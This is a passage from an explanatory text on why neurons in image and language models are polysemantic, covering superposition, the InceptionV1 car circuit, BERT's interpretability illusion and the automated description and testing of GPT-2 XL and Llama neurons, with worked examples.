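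At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons were pure while a few were heavily mixed. Many neurons also had one main feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from the main feature, and the mixture would show only at lower activations. ResNet-50's neuron 136, which responds strongly to snow and more weakly to dog-like animals, fits this pattern. Elhage and colleagues considered such resemblances suggestive, but wrote that it was very unclear how much of their results would carry over to real networks.

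In the toy models, features that often occur together get separate directions where possible, because they would otherwise interfere constantly, while features that rarely do are better candidates for sharing space. If there isn't room to keep correlated features apart, the network merges them and stores what they have in common. So superposition should produce neurons that mix things like cats and cars, which seldom appear in the same photograph.

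### Mixing without a shortage of neurons

Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. The weights are random before training, so by chance some neuron will respond slightly to two unrelated features. Training then strengthens both responses.

If each of 100 features is assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs of features will share a neuron on average, even though at least 900 neurons are unused. This is because there are 4,950 possible pairs, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing. The overlap does little harm if the two features never occur together. If they often do, training is more likely to separate them, so this explanation also works best for rare features.

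Neurons can also mix features without chance or a shortage of neurons. Features can have perpendicular directions, which don't interfere with each other, that don't line up with the neurons, as in the rotated scene classifier of Bau and colleagues. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of the features, without reference to neurons. Their definition requires that the directions overlap and that a decoder can recover each feature's value.

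A calculation may also call for a combination that looks odd to a reader. One way to multiply two numbers is

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

The product xy equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. With x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. A network could approximate the two squares with neurons that respond to x + y and x − y. The neuron for x + y would fire when either number was large, so it would seem to have two unrelated causes, even if the layer had many more neurons than features. Whether it is polysemantic depends on whether we count the sum as a feature.

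Features may also not be directions at all. If a network distinguishes two meanings by the size of an activation along the same direction, a description that names only the direction will look mixed. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that this can happen in common language models. Adding a certain vector to a model's activations steered it towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly Hewitt applied the vector. If the vector stood for one feature, applying it more strongly should have strengthened the same effect. Hewitt trained the vector to switch tasks this way, so the experiment shows how a model can process a direction, but not how it normally stores information.

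In the most extreme case, there are no separate features to find. Four neurons that are either on or off can give each of 16 items its own pattern. Each neuron is on for eight items that may have nothing in common, and no neuron or direction stands for any one item. A network could in principle memorise facts this way, though the known constructions often need weights far more precise than training is likely to produce.

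### The car circuit, read again

Cammarata, who found the car circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, withdrew the evidence from *Zoom In* in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. There, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

In the original interpretation, the dog units were a place to store the car signal until a later layer needed it. This requires something to read the combination. Suppose that a car adds 0.5 to each of three dog units, and a dog adds 1 to just one of them. A later unit that computes

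ReLU(D₁ + D₂ + D₃ − 1)

outputs 0.5 for a car and 0 for a dog, so it recovers the car from units that seem to be about dogs. According to Cammarata, nothing in InceptionV1 reads the combination in this way. The essay attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition. It adds that this was the only circuit of its kind that Cammarata and Olah ever published or that Cammarata ever saw, and that Cammarata knows of no one who has published a second.

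If this is right, it removes the main example of a real network using superposition to save neurons. It doesn't rule out superposition in Shi and colleagues' sense, which requires only that some decoder could recover the features. A researcher might be able to build a decoder that detects cars from the dog units. But the network itself wouldn't be using that code, so saving neurons couldn't explain why the connections exist.

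The essay's other main evidence comes from retraining. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to problems in the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and to weak tools, which made those layers look even less coherent. Other researchers later changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, and this also fixed most of the interpretability problem. With these changes, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easily interpretable.

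This is strong evidence against a simple shortage of neurons. If InceptionV1 had mixed its features because it had too few neurons, an equally large network trained on the same photographs should have had the same problem. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had several neurons for specific cars. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues sometimes merge correlated features in a similar way, but the superposition hypothesis is about unrelated features.

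Some earlier results fit less well. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that the newer ConvNeXt was harder for people to predict than InceptionV1, and Bau and colleagues found that batch normalization made AlexNet's units match fewer concepts. Neither study tested Cammarata's networks, and both used stricter tasks than asking whether a neuron is easily interpretable. Running Zimmermann's two-photograph test on the last layers of the original and retrained networks would be informative.

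The retrained networks also can't show directly why the original's neurons were mixed, because they have a different architecture. Cammarata therefore retrained the original design, which still produced messy later layers, and tracked how the hardest-to-interpret neurons developed. These neurons seemed to expand to inputs similar to those they already responded to, rather than to arbitrary new ones.

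### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization, and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. The clearest example comes from a language model, where a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" as well, and then "do it yourself". The first and last of these have no string of letters in common, so the neuron would look polysemantic to someone who didn't know about the step through "diy".

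The idea first appeared in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote before having watched neurons grow during training. Watching them grow is now easier, and Cammarata reports finding the same pattern everywhere. The essay also applies the idea to current language models and estimates that most of their neurons have one main job. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announces a labelling study to test that estimate.

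Saved copies of a network from different points in training are a much better way to test whether a neuron's triggers are related than a list of what it responds to after training. If new triggers develop from existing ones, each should be close to one the neuron already has, but if neurons pick up features only because those features don't interfere, new triggers should often be unrelated to the existing ones.

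People may see connections that aren't there. With enough intermediate steps, one could get from cat faces to car fronts, perhaps through round eyes and round headlights. A fair test would need a control, such as showing judges both real sequences of triggers and false ones assembled from different neurons, without telling them which are which. If they found the false sequences just as natural, their judgments would not be evidence that a neuron's triggers are related.

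A single label is not enough for a mixed neuron, even when its triggers are related. "iy" is a wrong description of a neuron that also fires on "do it yourself", and a high activation doesn't show which of the two was in the text. Recursive generalization makes a mixed neuron easier to understand, because there is an order to its triggers and a reason for them, but a reader still needs the full list.

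### Compression in the stream

Superposition could occur in a transformer's residual stream or in its MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it only in the residual stream. The claim is about models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

Linsefors gives four reasons. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, the stream needs compression much more, and correcting the resulting errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Fourth, VPD, a method that splits a trained network's weights into components, finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

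Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons across its 32 layers, and all of them write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so their output directions have to overlap. There is less need for overlap inside an MLP layer, because each neuron has its own activation and the layer is wider than the stream feeding it.

Two random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so if k features are active at full strength, interference adds an error of roughly √(k/m) to the reading of any one of them. With 100 active features in Llama's stream, that is about 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. A threshold can keep a neuron from responding to an error of that size. But if the neurons' own activations were also in superposition, every layer would add more errors and pass them to the next. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, earlier theoretical work by Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq, identifies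 a similar problem in its construction, where the main source of error is signal that leaks from active circuits into circuits that should be inactive.

The absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues packed several features into each neuron, so superposition in neurons is possible. But these networks had only one hidden layer, so errors could not accumulate across layers. That makes them weak evidence against Linsefors, whose argument is about full-sized transformers. The count of components is also less decisive than it looks, because it shows that the MLP layers have fewer components than neurons only if VPD finds all the components and divides them correctly.

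*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an August 2026 article by researchers at Anthropic, starts from the opposite premise, that neurons are polysemantic, with each contributing to different features in different contexts. The researchers agree with Linsefors that the narrow stream causes interference, and add that it would occur even with a perfect list of features.

Part of this disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. A neuron can contribute to different features in different contexts even if there are no more features than neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also distinguish mixing across contexts from mixing at the same moment. They find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

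### Telling the causes apart

The explanations lead to different predictions about which triggers share a neuron and what happens when a layer gets more neurons while the data stay the same.

| Explanation | Triggers that share a neuron | With more neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Sparse features that rarely occur together | Mixing disappears once every feature has room |
| Chance | Random sets of features | Mixing falls gradually, and some remains even with room to spare |
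| Features not aligned with neurons | Any features | Mixing may continue, but a rotation separates the features |
| Growth of offshoots | Features close to ones the neuron already has | Broad neurons divide into more specific ones |

Cammarata's networks of different sizes come closest to this experiment, and their results match the last row. A full test would also measure how related the triggers are, against a control, and vary the width of one layer without changing the rest of the architecture. More than one row could be true of the same network.

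Nobody knows how many features InceptionV1 or a language model has, so experiments that change the number of neurons are more likely to settle why neurons mix unrelated things than attempts to count the features and compare that count with the number of neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that a sparse autoencoder can divide some polysemantic neurons into purer parts, and such methods can produce lists much longer than the number of neurons. But the researcher chooses the length of the list, and Shi and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder can split one feature of the network into several entries. Elhage and colleagues had trouble even defining a feature, and worked with three tentative definitions. They knew the number of features in their toy models because they had put them there.

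## A BERT neuron whose meaning changed with the text

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI reported a unit in a language model that seemed to have one clear meaning. Its activation tracked whether a product review was favourable. This raised the hope that neurons in text models might be easy to describe.

### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a model trained only to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon reviews. The model was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer. It kept a running summary of the text in 4,096 units, which it updated after every byte.

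Radford and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge reviews from the final values of these units, and noticed that one unit stood out. They correctly classified 92.30% of the film reviews in the IMDB dataset using a single threshold on that unit, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), said the unit contained "almost all of the sentiment signal".

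They also held the unit at +1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews. At +1 the model wrote praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it wrote complaints about broken products and wasted money. The negative reviews sometimes contained favourable sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. The unit's activation follows the sentiment of the input, and changing the activation changes the sentiment of the output.

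Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, retrained the classifier with and without the unit, and their results contradicted the claim that one unit holds almost all of the signal.

| Units given to the classifier | Sentences from film reviews | Full film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 91.77% |
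| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 91.46% |

Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets did better than the sentiment unit on the single sentences. Other units must therefore also carry plenty of information about sentiment. This doesn't contradict the writing experiment, because they removed the unit from the classifier's inputs and not from the language model. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every sentence, accuracy with the full set of units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. The units seem to reflect the latest words more than the text as a whole.

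Both papers tested the single unit only on reviews. "Sentiment" describes it well there, but nobody had checked how it responds to recipes or contracts.

### One neuron, four collections of text

BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018. It turns text into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran it on 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked up the sentences that most activated each of several neurons. In three of the collections, the top sentences for neuron 221 had these things in common:

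| Collection | Sentences | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Events, with the date at the start |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Characters taking out an object, such as a business card |

The fourth collection was a random sample of 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions would have called neuron 221 a song neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues named this an interpretability illusion, in which the top examples share a clear pattern that changes with the text.

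To see how common it was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a random mixture of all the neurons), or ten sentences picked at random. Two people judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
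|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns they found for neurons. But the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The sample was small. The four collections had 25 sets for neurons in total, which probably covered fewer than 25 different neurons.

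Random directions did as well as neurons in BERT, whereas in the scene classifier of Bau and colleagues random mixtures matched far fewer concepts than single units did. This is probably because Bolukbasi and colleagues counted as neurons the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer outputs at a special token marking the start of the text. No single one of these numbers has to mean anything, as with the numbers in a residual stream. For this reason, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, reserve the word "neuron" for MLP neurons, and would expect BERT's 768 numbers to look mixed even without superposition. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that MLP neurons are mixed. The warning about top examples applies more broadly, to any number that can be used to rank text.

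### Why every collection has a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow part of English. A simple classifier could usually tell from a sentence's 768 numbers which collection it came from, so the four collections occupy different regions of the space. In a given direction, the most extreme Quora question and the most extreme sentence from a novel are therefore likely to be about different things.

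The second cause, which explains why there are patterns at all, is that BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers. If a question about a song lyric lies at the edge of the Quora region, other questions about lyrics lie near it and also make the top ten, even if the direction has nothing to do with songs. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a neuron's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets overlapped more for neurons and directions with a pattern (0.026, where 1 is complete overlap) than for those without one (0.010). The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are low.

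A few odd sentences also appeared repeatedly in the neurons' top-ten lists. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of sentences.

The third cause is the annotators. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25.

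Some directions in BERT do have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each of four collections into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often each word appeared in each band. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily across all five bands for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single collection, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. This happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, compared with less than one in ten million expected by chance if the collections were independent. Because these trends run through the whole range of activations, reading only the ten sentences that activate a neuron most is a poor way to find them.

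### Ten activations out of a million

The ten strongest of a million activations are 0.001% of the data and give no information about the other 999,990. They can be misleading even when the neuron's second role is much more common than its first.

Suppose a neuron fires on 10,000 of a million passages. A thousand of these are in French, with an average activation of 8, and the other 9,000 are recipes, with an average of 5. Activations in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The tenth-highest French passage then has an activation of about 10.3. A recipe would have to be more than five standard deviations above its average to reach the top ten, and the chance that any of the 9,000 does so is below one in a thousand. The top ten are therefore almost certainly all in French, although 90% of the passages that make the neuron fire are recipes. Reading the top 512 passages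 wouldn't help much, because only about 12 of them would be recipes.

Gurnee and colleagues found a real neuron much like this in the smallest of the Pythia language models, a family built for research. It fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". But in 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were pieces of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

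A larger sample of the same text makes it easier to find the true top ten, but doesn't help with the rest of the range or with other kinds of text. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey methods that describe neurons automatically and list the text each one used. For Llama 3.1 8B alone, the sources include chatbot conversations, web pages and The Pile, a large mixed collection. Two descriptions of one Llama neuron might therefore differ only because their authors searched different text. Critics in 2026 also objected that the choice of text can make a description look better than it is.

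Statistical theory can help with part of this. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that choosing the concept that best fits a neuron is like training a model to fit data, so standard results about overfitting apply. Suppose we score |C| concepts by how often each agrees with the neuron on n inputs. With probability 1 − δ, every score is within

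r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

of its true value. For 20,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, r is 0.026, so no score is likely to be off by more than 2.6 percentage points. Yan and colleagues also redraw the dataset many times, label the neuron each time, and report a set of candidate concepts instead of one.

That work used image networks, but its mathematics applies more generally, as does its main assumption that future inputs resemble the sample. This assumption fails for neuron 221 when the kind of text changes. Resampling the Quora questions a thousand times would keep turning up songs, even though the neuron responds to something different in other text.

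### How precisely, and how completely

Gurnee and colleagues started from a property, such as "this text is in French", and looked for the neurons that best detect it. Their method, sparse probing, trains a classifier that may use at most k neurons. With k = 1, it finds the best single neuron. They tested over 100 properties on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

Two numbers describe how well a neuron tracks a property. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings where the property is present, and recall is the share of cases with the property where the neuron fires. If 1,000 tokens are French and a neuron fires on 1,200 tokens, 900 of them French, its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. The F1 score combines the two:

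F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.82

Precision and recall can also help correct a description. If recall is high but precision is low, the neuron responds to something broader than the property, or to other things as well. If precision is high but recall is low, it probably responds to something narrower, such as French nouns.

Some neurons in the middle layers respond to very specific kinds of text. One fires on almost every French token and almost nothing else, except for French names and similar words in other languages. Another fires on the word "return" in Go code, but not in other programming languages. Setting a French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8%, with almost no change for other languages. In the largest model, which has 524,288 neurons, the rise was only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues think each of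 these neurons has one meaning, but note that a rare second meaning is hard to rule out.

Even a very high F1 score depends on the text used to measure it. One neuron scored above 0.95 as a detector of the titles of scientific papers, but less than half of its activations were on titles, and most of the rest were on section headings. Suppose a million tokens include 100 from titles and 120 from headings. If the neuron fires on those 220 and nothing else, its precision as a title detector is 45%. But a test set of the 100 title tokens and 10,000 random others would include only about one heading token, so the neuron's precision there would be about 99%.

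A simple check can show that a neuron's label is wrong. The researchers found neurons that respond to the names of athletes in particular sports, then computed each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary. Most responded to anything about their sport, but the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

### Phrases in the early layers

Neurons in early layers seemed to respond to a much more mixed set of inputs. Gurnee and colleagues searched these layers for neurons that detect any of 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", that mean something different from their separate words. Many neurons fired on a phrase but not on either of its words in other combinations. On a wider range of text, these neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases.

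Several such neurons can still identify a phrase together. Suppose three neurons all respond to "social security", but otherwise to different things:

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| prime factors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| magnetic field | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A later layer that checks whether the sum exceeds 2 detects "social security" and nothing else in the table. In one Pythia model, summing the activations of three real neurons separated the phrase almost perfectly from all other observed token combinations. Phrases suit this scheme because only one can end at each token, so the neurons never have to represent two phrases at once.

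Gurnee and colleagues regard this as superposition in a real language model. Unlike in the BERT experiment, single neurons recognised the phrases better than random mixtures of neurons did, so features pointing in arbitrary directions don't fully explain the mixing. But the researchers argued, without counting the features, that there must be more phrases and names worth detecting than there are neurons. They also didn't follow the neurons through training, as Cammarata later did to test whether a neuron's triggers had developed from one another.

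### A description for each part of the range

Another remedy is to describe each range of a neuron's activations separately, as La Rosa and colleagues did for image networks. For example, neuron 140 of ResNet-50 responds to birds across almost its whole activation range, but Oikarinen and Weng found that it responds to different kinds of bird at different activation levels.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Like the BERT study, it treats the numbers in a layer's output as neurons. It takes texts with known topics, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's activation for each topic, and assigns the topic the range

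μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

which covers almost 99% of a bell curve. In Llama 3.2 3B, neuron 1525 gave middling activations for technology news about computer chips. Technology stories near the top of the range also involved business, such as subscription plans, while those near the bottom touched on sport or world affairs.

To test the ranges, the researchers tried to make models fail on one topic without harming the others. They compared setting many neurons to zero regardless of activation with setting them to zero only when their activation fell in the topic's range. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points.

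| Model and texts | Method | Target topic | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encyclopedia entries | Whole neurons | 81.0 | 15.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia entries | Ranges only | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | Whole neurons | 93.4 | 66.0 |
| Llama, news | Ranges only | 93.5 | 48.4 |

The ranges did much less damage to other topics in GPT-2, but the damage was still severe in Llama. Such wide ranges overlap unless the topics' averages are far apart. If two topics average 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the first topic's range runs from −2.5 to 2.5 and includes 93% of the second topic's activations. So a range can show which topics are more likely at a given activation, but often not which one is present. The overlap was greatest in the early layers.

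Another approach is to write several descriptions for each neuron. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draft one broad description, split it into separate conditions, and group similar ones. The model then rewrites each group's description over several rounds, using a score for how well the description predicts the neuron's activations. The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in the smaller Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting raised the scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10. But the first draft is based only on the texts that activate the neuron most, so in the example of French and recipes, all the descriptions could be about French.

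## GPT-2's 307,200 neurons described by GPT-4, and how such descriptions are tested

Language models have too many neurons for people to describe each one. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 MLP neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report that an expert took about 3.6 minutes to describe a neuron. At that pace, describing all of GPT-2 XL's neurons would take over 18,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the descriptions instead. GPT-4 also graded them, because there were too many to check by hand.

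### Describing, guessing and comparing

The method has three steps, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain in notes for a university course:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and keep the 20 that most activate the neuron. Show these to GPT-4, with the activation on each token, and ask for a short description of what makes the neuron fire.
2. Give GPT-4 the description and some text without the activations, and have it guess the neuron's activation on each token. A model in this role is called the simulator.
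3. Compare the guesses with the real activations.

The activations are scaled from 0 to 10. According to Choi and colleagues, each guess is an average of these numbers, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each one. If the simulator gives 8 a probability of 70% and 0 a probability of 30%, the guess is 5.6.

The simulation score is the correlation between the guesses s and the real activations a:

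score = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) / √[Σ(s − s̄)² · Σ(a − ā)²]

Here s̄ and ā are the averages, and the sums run over all tokens. A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Suppose the description is "days of the week" and the text is "On Monday she posted on Facebook". The simulator predicts an activation of 6 for "Monday" and 0 for everything else, but the neuron also fires on "Facebook". The average prediction is 1 and the average activation is 2.

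| Word | Guess, s | Activation, a | s − 1 | a − 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Monday | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| she | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| posted | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| on | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Facebook | 0 | 6 | −1 | 4 | −4 |

The products add up to 24, the squares of the fourth column to 30, and the squares of the fifth to 48, so the score is 24/√(30 × 48) = 0.63. Guessing 10 for "Monday" instead of 6 would give the same score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. A description that also covered "Facebook" could score 1.

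A score pools the tokens of several excerpts. Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random excerpts might not contain any strong activations. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on five top-activating excerpts and five random ones, which they called top-and-random scoring.

They had a second measure, the ablation score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the guesses while GPT-2 XL runs and measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change. It then compares this change with the change from replacing the activations with their average:

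ablation score = 1 − (change with the guesses) / (change with the average)

If the average changes the probabilities by 0.020 and the guesses change them by 0.005, the score is 0.75. This measure more closely reflects what the neuron does in the model, but it takes a lot of computation. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores, in case GPT-4 was writing descriptions that only another copy of GPT-4 could use.

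### Mostly low scores

Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.151. In its summary of the project, OpenAI says that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and that GPT-4's were worse than those written by people. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI says most of these neurons are not very interesting.

Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when Bills and colleagues applied the method to larger models. OpenAI suggests that larger models might score lower because their later layers are harder to explain. Scores rose slowly as the model writing the descriptions became more capable. They also rose when GPT-4 was asked to think of counterexamples and revise its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

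A low score can mean that the description is bad, that the simulator is bad at using it, or that no short description fits the neuron. Another experiment suggests that the neurons are at least partly responsible for the low scores. Bau and colleagues had tested only random mixtures of units, so Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 of GPT-2 XL for mixtures that are easy to describe. They started with a random mixture, had GPT-4 describe it and guess its activations, adjusted the mixture so that its activations better matched the guesses, and repeated these steps.

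The resulting mixtures had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. So GPT-4 could write and use accurate descriptions of some mixtures in that layer. But the search was designed to raise the score, and a mixture that is easy to describe may have no special role in the model.

### Testing the highest-scoring descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each one as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the description covers and nothing else.

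To test the first part, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence containing each one. To test the second, they searched a large collection of text for tokens that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and left out the bad or ambiguous ones.

The neurons fired on only 64% of the inputs that their descriptions covered (precision), and the descriptions covered only 50% of the inputs that made the neurons fire (recall). The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 when Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons. Gurnee and colleagues used "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treated the neuron as a detector of a property, whereas here the description is a predictor of the neuron.

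This is a strict test, because any activation above zero counts as firing. GPT-4 had seen only the strongest activations, so some of the inputs it missed may have activated the neuron only weakly. But that can't explain why the neuron didn't fire at all on 36% of the inputs that should have made it fire according to its description.

The "days of the week" example is based on a real neuron from this study. It also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and when it fails to fire on a day, there is no "on" before it. Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, responds about as strongly to large ones. Huang and colleagues read 100 descriptions that missed some of the neuron's inputs, and in at least six, the missed inputs included such opposites. Most of the missed inputs were unrelated to the description but often had something in common with each other.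 This suggests that many of these neurons are polysemantic, even though their descriptions were the highest-scoring in the model.

Huang and colleagues give an example of how a wrong description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000" and "2001". The top-activating excerpts all contain "2000", so they can't expose the mistake. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%. Otherwise, the description can get a perfect score despite being wrong about one of its two numbers.

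Among the 300 descriptions, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a description with a simulation score of 0.95 was no more reliable than one with 0.82. However, all 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations are often weak within such a narrow range, so this result doesn't show that the simulation score is useless.

Some descriptions are also too vague to test. More than 30% of all descriptions contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest that descriptions might be better written in a programming language.

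### Changing the neurons

Huang and colleagues also copied activations from one run of GPT-2 XL into another to test whether the model uses these neurons as their descriptions imply. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour like this. They also tried groups of neurons whose descriptions mention the same concept, such as numbers, verbs or places. The concepts they chose cover about 80,000 of the descriptions. For each task, they selected a percentage of the neurons by the score of the relevant description, by how well each neuron's activation tracked the relevant words in the test prompts, or at random.

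On most tasks, the neurons selected by description had about as much effect as random ones. They had more effect than random ones only for numbers. Neurons selected by their activations had far more effect in every case. In the first layer, the best 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer.

The result for single neurons isn't surprising, since a model can spread a concept over many neurons, and removing one unit from an image classifier usually changes little too. The result for groups is more damaging to the descriptions, because some neurons did matter for these tasks and the descriptions didn't help find them. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because selecting neurons by their activations used the test prompts, which GPT-4 hadn't seen.

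The descriptions also weren't meant to cover a neuron's effect on the output. OpenAI points out that a neuron that fires on full stops might signal to later layers that a capital letter is likely to come next, or it might count sentences.

### Every neuron in a Llama model

Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research lab, improved the method and applied it to all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 layers. They searched a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text for the excerpts that most activated each neuron.

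Llama's gated neurons can have large negative activations as well as positive ones, so Choi and colleagues described each sign, or pole, separately. For each neuron, they wrote one description from the excerpts with the most positive activations and another from those with the most negative, for a total of 917,504 descriptions. The two poles are often related. For example, one neuron's negative pole responds to places in the Pacific Northwest, while its positive pole responds to phrases such as "east coast" and "Eastern Sierra". A list of only the largest positive activations would have missed the neuron's response to the Pacific Northwest.

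The biggest improvement came from writing many descriptions and keeping the best. For one neuron, five attempts had the following scores:

| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with particular capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
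| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

Scoring so many descriptions with a large model would have been too expensive, so Choi and colleagues trained a small simulator. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to read a description and a text and output a number from 0 to 10 for every token. They had no accurate descriptions to train it on at first, so they trained a first version on randomly chosen descriptions, used it to pick the best description for each of another 2,000 neurons, and trained the final simulator on those.

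They then trained the model that writes the descriptions:

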